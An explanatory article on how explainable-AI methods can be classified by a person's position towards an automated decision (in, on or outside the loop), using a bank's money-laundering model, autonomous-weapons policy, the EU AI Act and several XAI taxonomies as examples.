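# Classifying explainable AI methods by the role of the human user in the loop

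## Explainable AI and a person's three positions towards an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research and a set of methods that aim to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, usually to people. Some classifications of XAI sort explanations by the person's position towards an automated decision. A person in the loop has to approve a decision before it takes effect, a person on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself, and a person outside the loop may learn only afterwards that a machine has decided something about them.

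The idea of a program that people can follow is much older than the name "explainable AI". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces it to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that reason in a formal language people could understand and correct. Expert systems, built on knowledge collected from human specialists, grew out of that approach. They lost favour in the 1990s because much of what specialists know is implicit and hard to write down. Neural networks then became the more powerful option, but they are far harder to follow. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004 and caught on after DARPA, the US military's research agency, began working on the subject. The European Union's data protection law of 2018 gave companies a legal reason to pay attention to it.

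### Why some models are opaque

A hypothetical bank uses a machine-learning model to look for money laundering. The model's inputs, called features, are the transaction's amount, the number of recent cash deposits, the destination country and the age of the account. The model gives each transaction a score between 0 and 1, and the bank's software flags every transaction that scores above 0.80. The steps that lead from the features to the score were produced by a training procedure, not written by anyone at the bank. The procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until its scores fitted cases that investigators had already settled.

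Anyone with access can read those numbers, but reading them helps very little. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) attribute the opacity of deep neural networks to their size, which they gave as hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. The largest models now have far more. Size is only part of the problem, because even a very basic network's raw weights mean nothing to a person reading them, as Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas point out in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). This opacity is different from secrecy, because even if the bank published every weight in its model, its own engineers would still struggle to say why a particular transfer scored 0.91.

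Other models are readable by design. A decision tree is a series of if-then choices, so a person can follow a transaction from the first question to the decision. Schwalbe and Finzel call such models inherently interpretable, as long as the structure is not too complex for the person who has to use it, as a tree with forty thousand branches would be.

### What an explanation method takes in and gives out

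An explanation method takes in a model and, usually, one input to it. Some methods need no access to the inside of the model. They repeatedly change the input slightly and record the new score. Others use the model's weights and internal signals. The output is much smaller than the model, such as a short list of numbers, a sentence, a highlighted image or a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

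Schwalbe and Finzel name three parts of this arrangement. The explanandum is what needs explaining, here the bank's model or one of its scores. The explanator is the component that provides the explanation, and the explainee is whoever receives it. The explainee is often a person but can also be another program, as when software agents exchange explanations.

A local explanation concerns one output, such as the score of 0.91 for a single transfer. A global explanation concerns the whole model, for example which features tend to raise scores across all customers. Explanations also differ in when they arise. Post-hoc explanations are computed for a finished model that was not built to be understandable. A decision tree has its explanation built in, since the path through the tree is the explanation. The two distinctions are independent. For example, the path of one transaction through a tree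 is both local and built-in.

Three forms of explanation come up again and again in the literature. Each sample below describes the same transfer, which scored 0.91.

| Form | How a method obtains it | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Measure how much each feature contributes to the score and give it an importance score, as the methods LIME and SHAP do | "Six cash deposits in seven days: +0.41. Same-day transfer abroad: +0.27. Account open for eleven years: −0.06." |
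| Counterfactual | Search for a small change to the input that would have changed the output | "With three cash deposits in place of six, the score would have been 0.74, below the threshold." |
| Rule | Fit a short if-then statement to the model's behaviour | "If there are more than four cash deposits in seven days and a transfer abroad within 24 hours, then flag." |

These lines are much easier to understand than the computation behind them, but they leave some of it out. CERRE describes a permanent trade-off between how easy an explanation is to understand and how accurate and complete it is. A post-hoc explanation can also be readable but wrong about what the model computed, because a separate procedure produced it.

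How much an explanation clarifies also depends on who reads it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explanation relative to an audience, so the details and reasons a model gives count as an explanation only if they make its workings clear to the people who receive them. An engineer may find attribution scores useful, while a customer would find them baffling. For local explanations, CERRE says that the user's available time and technical expertise, along with the stakes of the decision, determine what an explanation should contain. A person's position towards the decision determines much of this in advance, especially how much time they have.

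### The three positions in one bank

The bank can put its model to work in three ways.

In the most cautious arrangement, an analyst reviews each flagged payment before it goes through. The analyst reads the score and the explanation beside it, then either releases the payment or reports it. This analyst is a human in the loop, a person who reviews each output before it takes effect. A local explanation, which covers only the payment under review, suits this role.

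The bank may instead let the software hold and release payments by itself while a supervisor watches a dashboard. The dashboard shows how many flags the model raises per hour and how they are distributed across countries and types of customer. If the number of flags triples overnight, the supervisor can suspend the model or move the threshold. In this arrangement, called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Transactions pass too quickly for the supervisor to read about each one.

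For the highest scores, the bank's software may freeze the customer's account at once, without involving staff. The customer finds out when a card stops working. The human is outside the loop because no person takes part in the decision. Explanations can still help the people who test the model before the bank starts using it, or the customer, an auditor or a court after the decision. Some explanations go only to other programs. What the law requires the bank to tell or do for the customer is a separate question.

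The model is the same in all three positions, so a position describes how an organisation uses the model. A bank can use all three at once, each for a different range of the model's scores.

Here, "the loop" means the decision loop. Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe people labelling examples or correcting a model's outputs to improve its learning. The two can overlap, for example if the bank retrains its model every month on the analyst's verdicts, so that each verdict both decides a case and becomes training data. In the third arrangement, nobody takes part in the decision to freeze the customer's account, even if hundreds of people labelled the old cases used to train the model.

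### Origins in the debate about autonomous weapons

The three positions became popular in large part through debates about military robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classified robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon needs a person's command before it can pick a target and attack. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human involvement. Military planners were already using this language. The report quotes a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

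Two days after that report, the Pentagon issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which uses different terms and classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the machine selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, are a subclass of the autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the two vocabularies and noted that the Pentagon's "autonomous" covers both weapons with a person on the loop and weapons that no person oversees.

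The Directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. The phrase never appears in the Department of Defense's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of the policy when it was revised, made the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that the department kept in its 2023 update. The update changed the definition of an autonomous weapon only by dropping the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). More changes may follow, since a 2026 White House memorandum ordered a review of the Directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't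 Need an Overhaul* responded by arguing that the term "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning.

The 2012 Directive also required a modest form of explanation suited to the operator's role. To support informed decisions, the interface had to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern the system's status more than the reasons for its behaviour, and they set the standard of clarity by what a person trained for that job can understand.

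The weapons debate also exposed a weakness in the three labels, because a person can hold a position in name only. *Losing Humanity* discusses the C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer remarked that its operator really has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they believe is the machine's better judgement. This is an expert's impression, not a count of overrides, but half a second is hardly enough to weigh any explanation. Human Rights Watch connects the problem to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is unreliable or wrong in the case at hand. It therefore treats a supervised weapon as out of the loop when the supervision is too limited to matter.

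A person can also have more control than a system's marketing suggests. According to Just Security, the defence company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, a rule that puts the operator in the loop even though the drone can act alone.

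Office workers can also have too little time to review an automated decision properly. If the bank's analyst has to clear 400 flags in an eight-hour shift, each one gets 72 seconds. The analyst is still formally in the loop, but whether they do more than confirm the score depends on the time available, their authority to disagree, and whether the explanation helps in 72 seconds.

### The European versions

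The vocabulary entered European AI policy in 2019 through the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed. The group kept the familiar names for its first two categories but widened the meaning of the second. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor its operation. The third category, "human-in-command", differs from "outside the loop". A human in command oversees the overall activity of the system, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

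The last category in the weapons scheme has no person involved, while the last in the European scheme has a person with authority over the whole system. Both can describe the bank's automatic freeze, because nobody takes part in the decision about the customer's account, but a director approved the practice and can abolish it. The director and the customer need different explanations, so a scheme that includes only one of them is incomplete.

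The EU's AI Act, the regulation that turned much of this discussion into law, puts its main demands on "high-risk" systems. It separates providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Article 13 concerns what providers must make clear to deployers. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 13* page reproduces, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Instructions for use have to cover, among other things:

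- the intended purpose and the tested level of accuracy;
- known circumstances that may create risks;
- where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output;
- the measures for human oversight, including technical ones that help deployers interpret outputs.

Most of this list describes the system as a whole, and some of it applies only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not oblige a provider to attach an explanation to every output. CERRE had criticised the draft Act for lacking a specific requirement for local explanations, which CERRE considered essential for effective oversight. The final text only partly addresses this criticism.

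According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable these overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly with the tools available. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also names automation bias, but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it.

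Article 14 does not mention loops. It covers both the analyst's power to reverse a single output and the supervisor's power to watch for anomalies or press the stop button, and it mostly leaves the choice between the two positions open. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance, where the law puts people in the loop by barring a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. As worded, the article also allows automatic decisions, provided that someone can effectively oversee the system that makes them.

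Neither article applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but a few days beforehand the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision had made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The money-laundering monitor in the bank example does a different job, and the Act may not class it as high-risk.

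The Act presumes that a system which conforms to the standards also complies with the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that was last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

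## Schemes that sort explanations by the person's position

The AI Act requires that overseers can interpret a high-risk system's output, but it does not specify which explanation suits an analyst, a supervisor or a customer. Researchers have proposed many classification schemes that could help with that choice. Most start from the technical properties of explanation methods, some from the person's role or expertise, and few from the person's position towards the decision.

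### Purposes, audiences and contexts drawn from EU law

The scheme that uses the loop most directly comes from CERRE, whose 2023 report went through the explanation duties in EU legislation, EU court rulings and a French administrative code. EU legislation did not use the term "explainability" at the time. It spoke of "main parameters", "reasons" or "meaningful information about the logic involved". CERRE worked out what each duty was for and arrived at five purposes:

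- Contestability: people need explanations to challenge a decision effectively. This is the main purpose of the explanation rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
- Empowerment: online platforms have to disclose the main parameters of their rankings, so that a business selling through a platform can work out how to rank higher. The same purpose includes reducing the advantage of whoever knows how the system works.
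- Control over system performance: the draft AI Act required documentation that would expose a system's weaknesses and limits.
- Evaluation of individual results: the EU's Court of Justice ruled that staff who review alerts from anti-terrorism algorithms must be able to understand the reasons for an alert, so that they can catch false alarms and discrimination.
- Public administration transparency: French law lets people ask which parameters and weights a public body applied to their case.

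The same texts pointed to four audiences: the data science team, the human operator, the person affected, and the regulator, judge or auditor. CERRE does not include improving a model among the purposes, even though data scientists are one of the audiences, because it expects market forces to drive that improvement.

CERRE adds four operational contexts, which differ mainly in how much time the reader has and what they need to do with the explanation.

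| Context | Reader | Time | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Expert data scientists | Not the main constraint | Finding faults and improving the model |
| Human on the loop | A supervisor with a dashboard and perhaps a stop button | Very short | Confirming that the system works properly, or showing that it needs intervention |
| Human in the loop | A person who checks every output before anyone acts on it | Very short | Deciding whether to accept the output |
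| Later challenge or investigation | The person affected, a regulator, an auditor or a data scientist | Much less limited | Finding out what happened, in order to contest the decision or improve the system |

The level of expertise is fixed only in design and testing. In the other three contexts, it depends on who holds the position. For example, a later challenge may involve a customer with no technical knowledge or an auditor with a great deal. CERRE compares the supervisor to a pilot who receives a warning from the autopilot, and gives a money-laundering alert as an example of work in the loop. It calls the four contexts "an oversimplification" that still helps to identify the constraints on an explanation.

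The contexts are points in time: before the system goes into use, before a decision, during a stream of decisions, and afterwards. The position "outside the loop" covers two of them, design and testing and a later challenge, though no context has that name. A later challenge can also concern a decision that a person made, such as when a customer contests the analyst's verdict on a payment.

The analyst and the supervisor both have very little time, but the analyst has to judge whether one output is right, while the supervisor has to judge whether the system is behaving normally. CERRE first presents all four contexts as settings for local explanations, which fits the supervisor poorly because a single transaction reveals little about how the whole system behaves.

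### The "meaningfulness" matrix

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions but doesn't define "meaningful". CERRE argues that an explanation can only be meaningful to a particular audience and for a particular purpose, so it uses a matrix of audiences and purposes. It fills in the matrix for a social media site's detector of terrorist content, which sends alerts to a human operator, and for a police system that detects terrorism risks. The table below combines the two completed matrices. Each filled cell gives the type of explanation needed, and an asterisk marks the cells that apply only to the police system.

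| Audience | Control over performance | Evaluation of individual results | Empowerment | Contestability | Public administration transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science team | Global and local | – | – | – | – |
| Human operator | Global and local | Local | – | – | – |
| Person affected | – | – | Global | Global and local | Global and local* |
| Regulator or judge | Global and local | Local | – | Global and local | Global and local* |

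Eight of the twenty cells are filled for the social media site and ten for the police. A private bank's money-laundering monitor would probably need the same eight as the social media site. The bank's analyst belongs in the cell for human operators who evaluate individual results, and needs local explanations. The supervisor belongs one cell to the left, with operators who control performance, and needs both local and global explanations.

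The contexts have no row or column, and the "human operator" row covers people both in and on the loop. Designers consider context at the next step, when they look for an explanation that works in each filled cell. CERRE recommends borrowing this step from user-centred design, the usual way of developing software interfaces. The designers establish who the user is, what tasks they have, how much they need to know and which form would convey it best. They build a prototype, give users set tasks to do with it, and then give them questionnaires and interview them. Four or five users are sometimes enough, but other cases need dozens or even hundreds. Results vary between users, so the aim is an explanation that works for most people.

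Under this proposal, the company that supplies the bank's model would choose default explanations and document the trade-offs. The bank would then test these explanations on its own staff and could change them. CERRE wants regulators to give guidance on this procedure rather than prescribe particular explanation techniques. It also advises regulators to consider user tests when assessing an explanation, because a regulator who imagines being the user may reach a conclusion that differs from the test results.

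The matrix is based on a reading of the law. Its two examples illustrate the method, but CERRE did not test whether explanations designed with the matrix work better than others. The cells show where someone needs an explanation, and the user tests are meant to determine which explanation would help them.

### A taxonomy that starts from the methods

Schwalbe and Finzel classified the explanation methods themselves, to help people compare and choose between them. They searched for work from 2010 to 2021, analysed more than 70 surveys of the field, merged synonyms, and arranged the result as a tree. Its three main branches follow the order in which someone would build an explanation system.

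The first branch, problem definition, covers the model's task, the type of data it takes in, and how far people can already understand the model. The bank's model sorts transactions into two classes using a table of features. Nobody can interpret the model directly, so the bank needs a post-hoc method.

The second branch describes the explanator. Its four parts include "Input", which covers what the method requires. For example, a model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one needs access to the model's internals. "Output" covers what the method explains, the type of information it gives and how it presents that information. "Interactivity" covers whether the user can explore and correct an explanation or only receive it.

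The last part of this branch, "mathematical constraints", contains formal properties of the explanator. A simpler model used as an explanation may have to be linear, so that the score is a weighted sum of the features, or monotonic, so that more cash deposits, for example, can never lower the score. Other constraints limit the size of the explanation or the number of times the method may query the model. The output may also have to be readable by solvers (programs that check logical statements automatically). Although these properties are defined formally, Schwalbe and Finzel describe them as helping people receive explanations, and they value linearity and monotonicity for their simplicity.

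The third branch contains metrics, which Schwalbe and Finzel group by how much human involvement they need:

- Functionally-grounded metrics need no human feedback. They include faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes.
- Human-grounded metrics involve people, often on simplified tasks. One of them measures how long a user takes to form a workable mental picture of the model.
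- Application-grounded metrics involve people using the finished system. They could show, for instance, whether the bank's analysts catch more money laundering with the explanations than without them.

In Schwalbe and Finzel's tree, users appear mainly under interactivity and metrics. They also matter to "accessibility", an output property that concerns how much effort the user has to make. The tree has no branch for the user's role or position, because Schwalbe and Finzel place the analysis of use cases, including the user's background, outside the scope of their work. They still recommend this analysis as the first step in designing an explanation system, and offer the tree as a list of properties for drawing up requirements.

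The tree can therefore include a person's position as a requirement. If the bank's analyst has 72 seconds per flag, an explanation must take well under 72 seconds to understand. If the supervisor has to judge the whole system, the bank needs a global method or a way to combine many local explanations.

### Roles and expertise

Role-based schemes lie between these two approaches. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett and colleagues (2018) argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom. Their model describes the roles that agents can have in relation to a machine-learning system, including those who are affected by the system but don't use it. They intended the model for researchers, developers and regulators who audit systems.

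*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, distinguishes model builders, model breakers and model consumers. It follows their work through the stages of conceptualising, building and deploying a model. At the bank, the data scientists would be builders, a team that looks for the model's faults would be breakers, and the analyst, and probably the supervisor, would be consumers. The differences between the loop positions all arise after deployment, so this scheme divides a model's development more finely than its use.

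The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO (2025) published in September, describes methods for achieving the explainability objectives of stakeholders, including academia, industry, policy makers and end users. According to the summary by BSI, the British standards body, it gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives throughout a system's life cycle. The stakeholder groups are too broad to distinguish the bank's analyst from the supervisor, since both work in industry and use the system. The specification is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards.

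Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, sort mainly by expertise. They found that only two of fifteen earlier surveys considered end users' needs. Their taxonomy treats XAI as a system of seven connected elements. One of these, "human-in-the-loop", covers the user's type, background knowledge, ability to understand the output, and involvement in training the model and producing explanations. The term does not refer to a person who approves decisions, so it could include both an analyst who reviews every payment and a customer who receives a letter three weeks later.

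Emamirad and colleagues applied the taxonomy to eleven published approaches and listed the intended users as experts for eight and novices for three. They put LIME, a feature attribution method, in the novice group and rated the knowledge it requires as medium. But they also write that all the methods appear to require the background knowledge of a domain expert. They did not test the methods on novices, so the ratings are weak evidence about what a novice would understand.

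A single scale from novice to expert also fits the bank badly. Emamirad and colleagues group domain experts with AI developers, as people who need to know whether a system works properly so that they can remove its errors. But the analyst may have investigated financial crime for twenty years without having trained a model, while the bank's data scientist may know the model thoroughly but not how launderers split up deposits. Each is an expert in one field and a novice in the other, so they would need different explanations of the same score.

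The phrase "human in the loop" has yet another meaning in the evaluation of explanations. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, describes a scheme from healthcare that divides metrics by whether they have a human in the loop, meaning a study participant. A bank could thus use a metric "with a human in the loop" to test explanations for a system that freezes accounts without human involvement.

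### Why taxonomies disagree about the same method

Taxonomies of methods might seem more objective than schemes based on roles, but they often disagree too. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative without a systematic search. He found four ways of building a taxonomy:

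- by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model, for example by slightly changing the input;
- by result, such as importance scores, examples or a simpler substitute model;
- by several separate dimensions, such as local or global and model-agnostic or model-specific;
- by a mixture of these.

One taxonomy classifies LIME as a surrogate model, another as "explanation by simplification", and a third as a feature importance method. All three labels are defensible. LIME removes parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model is a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the original, and its weights are importance scores. Because these categories overlap, a taxonomy that presents them as mutually exclusive is wrong.

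Taxonomies also disagree about how a method works. Speith cites DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, two methods that produce importance scores for neural networks. One taxonomy classifies DeepLIFT as based on changing the input and Integrated Gradients as based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Another groups Integrated Gradients with the methods that change the input and DeepLIFT with those that use the model's structure.

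One of the taxonomies that Speith reviewed lists SHAP's output format as numerical, while Schwalbe and Finzel list it as visual. SHAP calculates numbers, which software can then present as a chart, a table or a sentence, so the format depends partly on the developer. The format matters for the loop positions. Speith notes that text is less suitable for quick decisions because it takes time to read, and that numbers may not suit laypeople.

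His own taxonomy keeps the dimensions separate, adds functioning and result as further dimensions, and allows a method to belong to several categories. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. Similar questions can appear on different branches of the tree, so the same method can be the right choice for different purposes.

The table below sets out what the main schemes sort by and whether they use the person's position.

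| Scheme | Sorts by | Use of the loop positions |
|---|---|---|
| CERRE | Context, audience and purpose | In and on the loop are two of the four contexts |
| Tomsett and colleagues | Role in relation to the system | None |
| *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* | Role and stage of development | None |
| Emamirad and colleagues | Elements of an XAI system, including user type and knowledge | Uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop", but for the user in general |
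| ISO | Stakeholders and their objectives | None in its stated scope |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Properties of methods, and metrics | None |
| Speith | Properties of methods | None |

### One SHAP chart in four contexts

These schemes are easier to tell apart when the bank applies them to a single explanation, such as a SHAP chart for the transfer that scored 0.91. The chart starts from the model's average score on a reference set of transactions, here 0.22, and adds a bar for each feature: +0.41 for six cash deposits in seven days, +0.27 for the same-day transfer abroad, +0.07 for the amount and −0.06 for the eleven-year-old account. The starting value and the bars add up to 0.91.

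Schwalbe and Finzel classify SHAP as a post-hoc, model-agnostic and local method that explains a model's processing visually, through feature importance and contrast. This classification does not depend on who is viewing the explanation.

During design and testing, the data science team wants to know whether the model relies on sensible features. One chart is weak evidence, but the team has time to compute thousands. It might discover, for example, that the age of the account lowers scores for domestic customers but not for recent immigrants. Used this way, a local method contributes to a global explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a similar technique, SpRAy, which groups the local attributions of many samples to find patterns in a model's overall behaviour.

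The supervisor on the loop sees the number of flags triple overnight. The chart for an individual transfer shows that the destination added 0.27 to its score, but not whether that is unusual. A dashboard could instead show each feature's average bar over the past hour next to its average for the previous week. If the destination bar has jumped from 0.05 to 0.30 while the others have barely moved, the supervisor knows to look at the destinations. The supervisor could then open the charts for individual transfers to see the details.

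The chart best suits the analyst in the loop. CERRE gives almost the same example, in which a bank officer needs to understand why a transaction or customer counts as high-risk before reporting it to the authorities. The longest bar directs the analyst to the cash deposits. These have an innocent explanation if the customer owns a bakery and pays in its takings almost every day, but the chart cannot show whether this is the case because it shows only how much weight the model gave the deposits. The two shortest bars may distract an analyst who has 72 seconds available.

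Suppose the analyst reports the transfer and the customer later challenges the decision. The customer has weeks to study the explanation, but "+0.41" probably means nothing to them. CERRE says an output may be wrong because of incorrect input data or a faulty model. If the bank counted three deposits twice, the customer can spot the error from the words "six cash deposits" without the bar. To show that the model is biased, an auditor would have to compare charts from many similar customers. The customer and the auditor therefore need different material even though they are in the same context.

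### Methods and uses

The chart's technical classification was the same in all four contexts, but its reader, purpose and adequacy changed. The loop positions therefore classify uses of explanations, while schemes like Schwalbe and Finzel's or Speith's classify methods, and role-based schemes classify readers. It would be a mistake to call SHAP "an in-the-loop method", just as it is doubtful to call LIME a method for novices.

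CERRE also gives the example of t-SNE, which draws data with hundreds of features as a two-dimensional map, placing similar items close together. Machine-learning engineers have long used it, and it may also help scientists explore a large dataset. But someone without a degree in computer science or mathematics has little chance of understanding the map.

The properties of a method still limit its uses. A method that must query the model many times may be too slow for a payment waiting for approval but acceptable in an investigation that takes a month. A purely global method cannot explain why this transfer scored 0.91. The two kinds of scheme therefore work best in sequence. The bank can use the position, audience and purpose to set requirements, use a taxonomy of methods to find candidates that meet them, and then test the candidates on the people who will use them.

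This distinction also helps when one person holds two positions. In a small bank, the same employee may review flagged payments and watch the dashboard. Even a full-time analyst may notice that the last thirty flags all concern the same country and begin to suspect the model. A scheme that sorts people would have to put this employee in one category, but a scheme that sorts uses can match the payment with a local explanation and the suspicion with an overview. Both tasks fall under the audience "human operator", so only the context separates them. The bank also needs the audience dimension, because the customer and the auditor share a context and differ only in audience.

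If the bank retrains its model on the analyst's verdicts, the analyst may also need to correct the model's explanations. They may agree with a flag but see that the model raised it for a bad reason, and a "confirm" button would give the model no information about that mistake. Schwalbe and Finzel mention CAIPI, a system that lets users respond to wrong explanations as well as wrong labels. A read-only SHAP chart does not allow this.

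A reviewer who approves everything is harder to classify. Suppose the analyst confirms all 400 flags every day. The analyst is formally in the loop, but the outcome is the same as if the software had reported every flagged payment by itself. If only one flag in ten is justified, the analyst reports 360 innocent payments a day.

A high approval rate does not prove that the analyst has stopped checking, because a very accurate model would also produce one. To test this, the bank could mix in twenty payments it knows are harmless and give them high scores. If the analyst confirms all twenty, the review has no effect. A better chart may not solve the problem, since CERRE cites research in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

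CERRE's definition of the in-the-loop context requires a person to evaluate each output, so an analyst who only clicks "confirm" does not meet it. Human Rights Watch similarly classified weapons with token human supervision as out of the loop. The classification also matters legally because, as CERRE explains, the GDPR's special rules on explanation cover decisions without significant human involvement. A bank that classifies the system by its analyst's job description might give the analyst a chart but not explain decisions to its customers, even though they are in effect subject to automatic decisions and may have a right to an explanation.

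## What the schemes mean by understanding, explicability and transparency

An analyst who reads every explanation but still doesn't understand why the model gave a payment a score of 0.91 is hardly better able to disagree with the model than one who only clicks "confirm". The standard an explanation has to meet therefore depends on what counts as understanding, and Schwalbe and Finzel base most of their vocabulary on that word. Their definitions draw mainly on *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020), a proposal for AI systems that assist doctors, and on *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) by the philosopher Andrés Páez.

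### How the definitions depend on each other

| Term | Meaning for Schwalbe and Finzel | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A person's ability to recognise correlations and the context of a problem. It is mechanistic (how does it work?) or functional (what is it for?) | – |
| Explicability | The model's properties are open to inspection | – |
| Explainability | The context of the system's reasoning, the model itself or the evidence for an output is accessible in a form that a person can understand | Explicability and understanding |
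| Transparency | A person can understand mechanistically how the model reaches its outputs | Mechanistic understanding |
| Interpretability | The model's decisions have a global or local explanation, and a person can also understand the model's purpose | Mechanistic and functional understanding |
| Comprehensibility | The system offers local and global explanations, a person understands its purpose, and that person can explore the explanations step by step or correct the system | Explanations, functional understanding and interactivity |

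Every term except explicability involves a person who understands something. The bank can show that its model is explicable by checking that the weights are accessible, without asking whether anyone understands them. For Bruckert and colleagues, explicability means that an explanation is possible. They treat it as only a first step and add that presenting facts is not enough for people to build an understanding.

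The definitions fit less well when the recipient is a program. An explainee can be a program, but Schwalbe and Finzel define explaining as enabling a human to understand a model and its purpose. If the bank's model sends its reasons to a second program that ranks cases by urgency, that program is an explainee, but their definition doesn't count this as explaining. Only explicability applies to this case without adjustment.

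The definitions are also circular, because they treat understanding as both a precondition for explanations and the aim of explaining. This is harmless if the things being understood are different. For example, the analyst must already understand how customers normally use their accounts before an explanation can help the analyst understand the model.

Bruckert and colleagues also associate transparency with experts in the field or in machine learning, who want to explore what the system has learned, and comprehensibility with people directly affected by a decision. On that view, the bank should offer its data scientists transparency and its customers comprehensibility. Schwalbe and Finzel's definitions refer only to "a human", so they do not distinguish between these two groups.

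Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience. They class logistic regression, a simple model that weighs each feature and turns the total into a probability, as transparent, but note that non-experts may still need extra explanations, mainly visual ones. They define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself, and an understandable model as one whose function a person can grasp without an explanation of its internal structure. Under these definitions, a person could find a model transparent without the mechanistic understanding that Schwalbe and Finzel require.

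### Mechanistic and functional understanding

Páez illustrates the difference between mechanistic and functional understanding with an example from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's work on the psychology of understanding. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at that time. Someone who gives the first reason understands the beep mechanistically, and someone who gives the second understands it functionally.

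Schwalbe and Finzel reduce functional understanding to knowing a system's purpose, for example that the bank's model looks for payments resembling past cases of money laundering. Páez's wider concept includes knowing which inputs go with which outputs, for example that more cash deposits go with higher scores, without knowing anything about the computation in between.

The two schemes therefore classify common explanation methods differently. Páez says LIME offers functional explanations because it does not examine how the model computes its decisions. Schwalbe and Finzel count local explanations towards mechanistic understanding, so a model-agnostic SHAP chart would give the analyst mechanistic understanding in their scheme but only functional understanding in Páez's. Páez's label describes the chart better, since it shows how much the cash deposits contributed to the score but not how the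 model combined them with the other inputs.

Páez warns against settling for functional understanding, which people often prefer and seem to find less demanding. A pattern that held in past data may fail in future data, and someone who knows only the pattern cannot tell when that will happen. Methods that aim at functional understanding are also more likely to follow users' expectations and so oversimplify. If a decision harms someone, the model's past accuracy does not help a court work out what went wrong. Páez accepts that a person choosing a book or film from recommendations has little reason to look for the mechanism.

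Páez's alternative is a simplified model that stands in for the original and shows how its parts relate. Such a model is never entirely true, but Páez argues that it doesn't have to be. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions, and this helps passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. The simplified model must resemble the original as closely as possible, and its limits must be clear.

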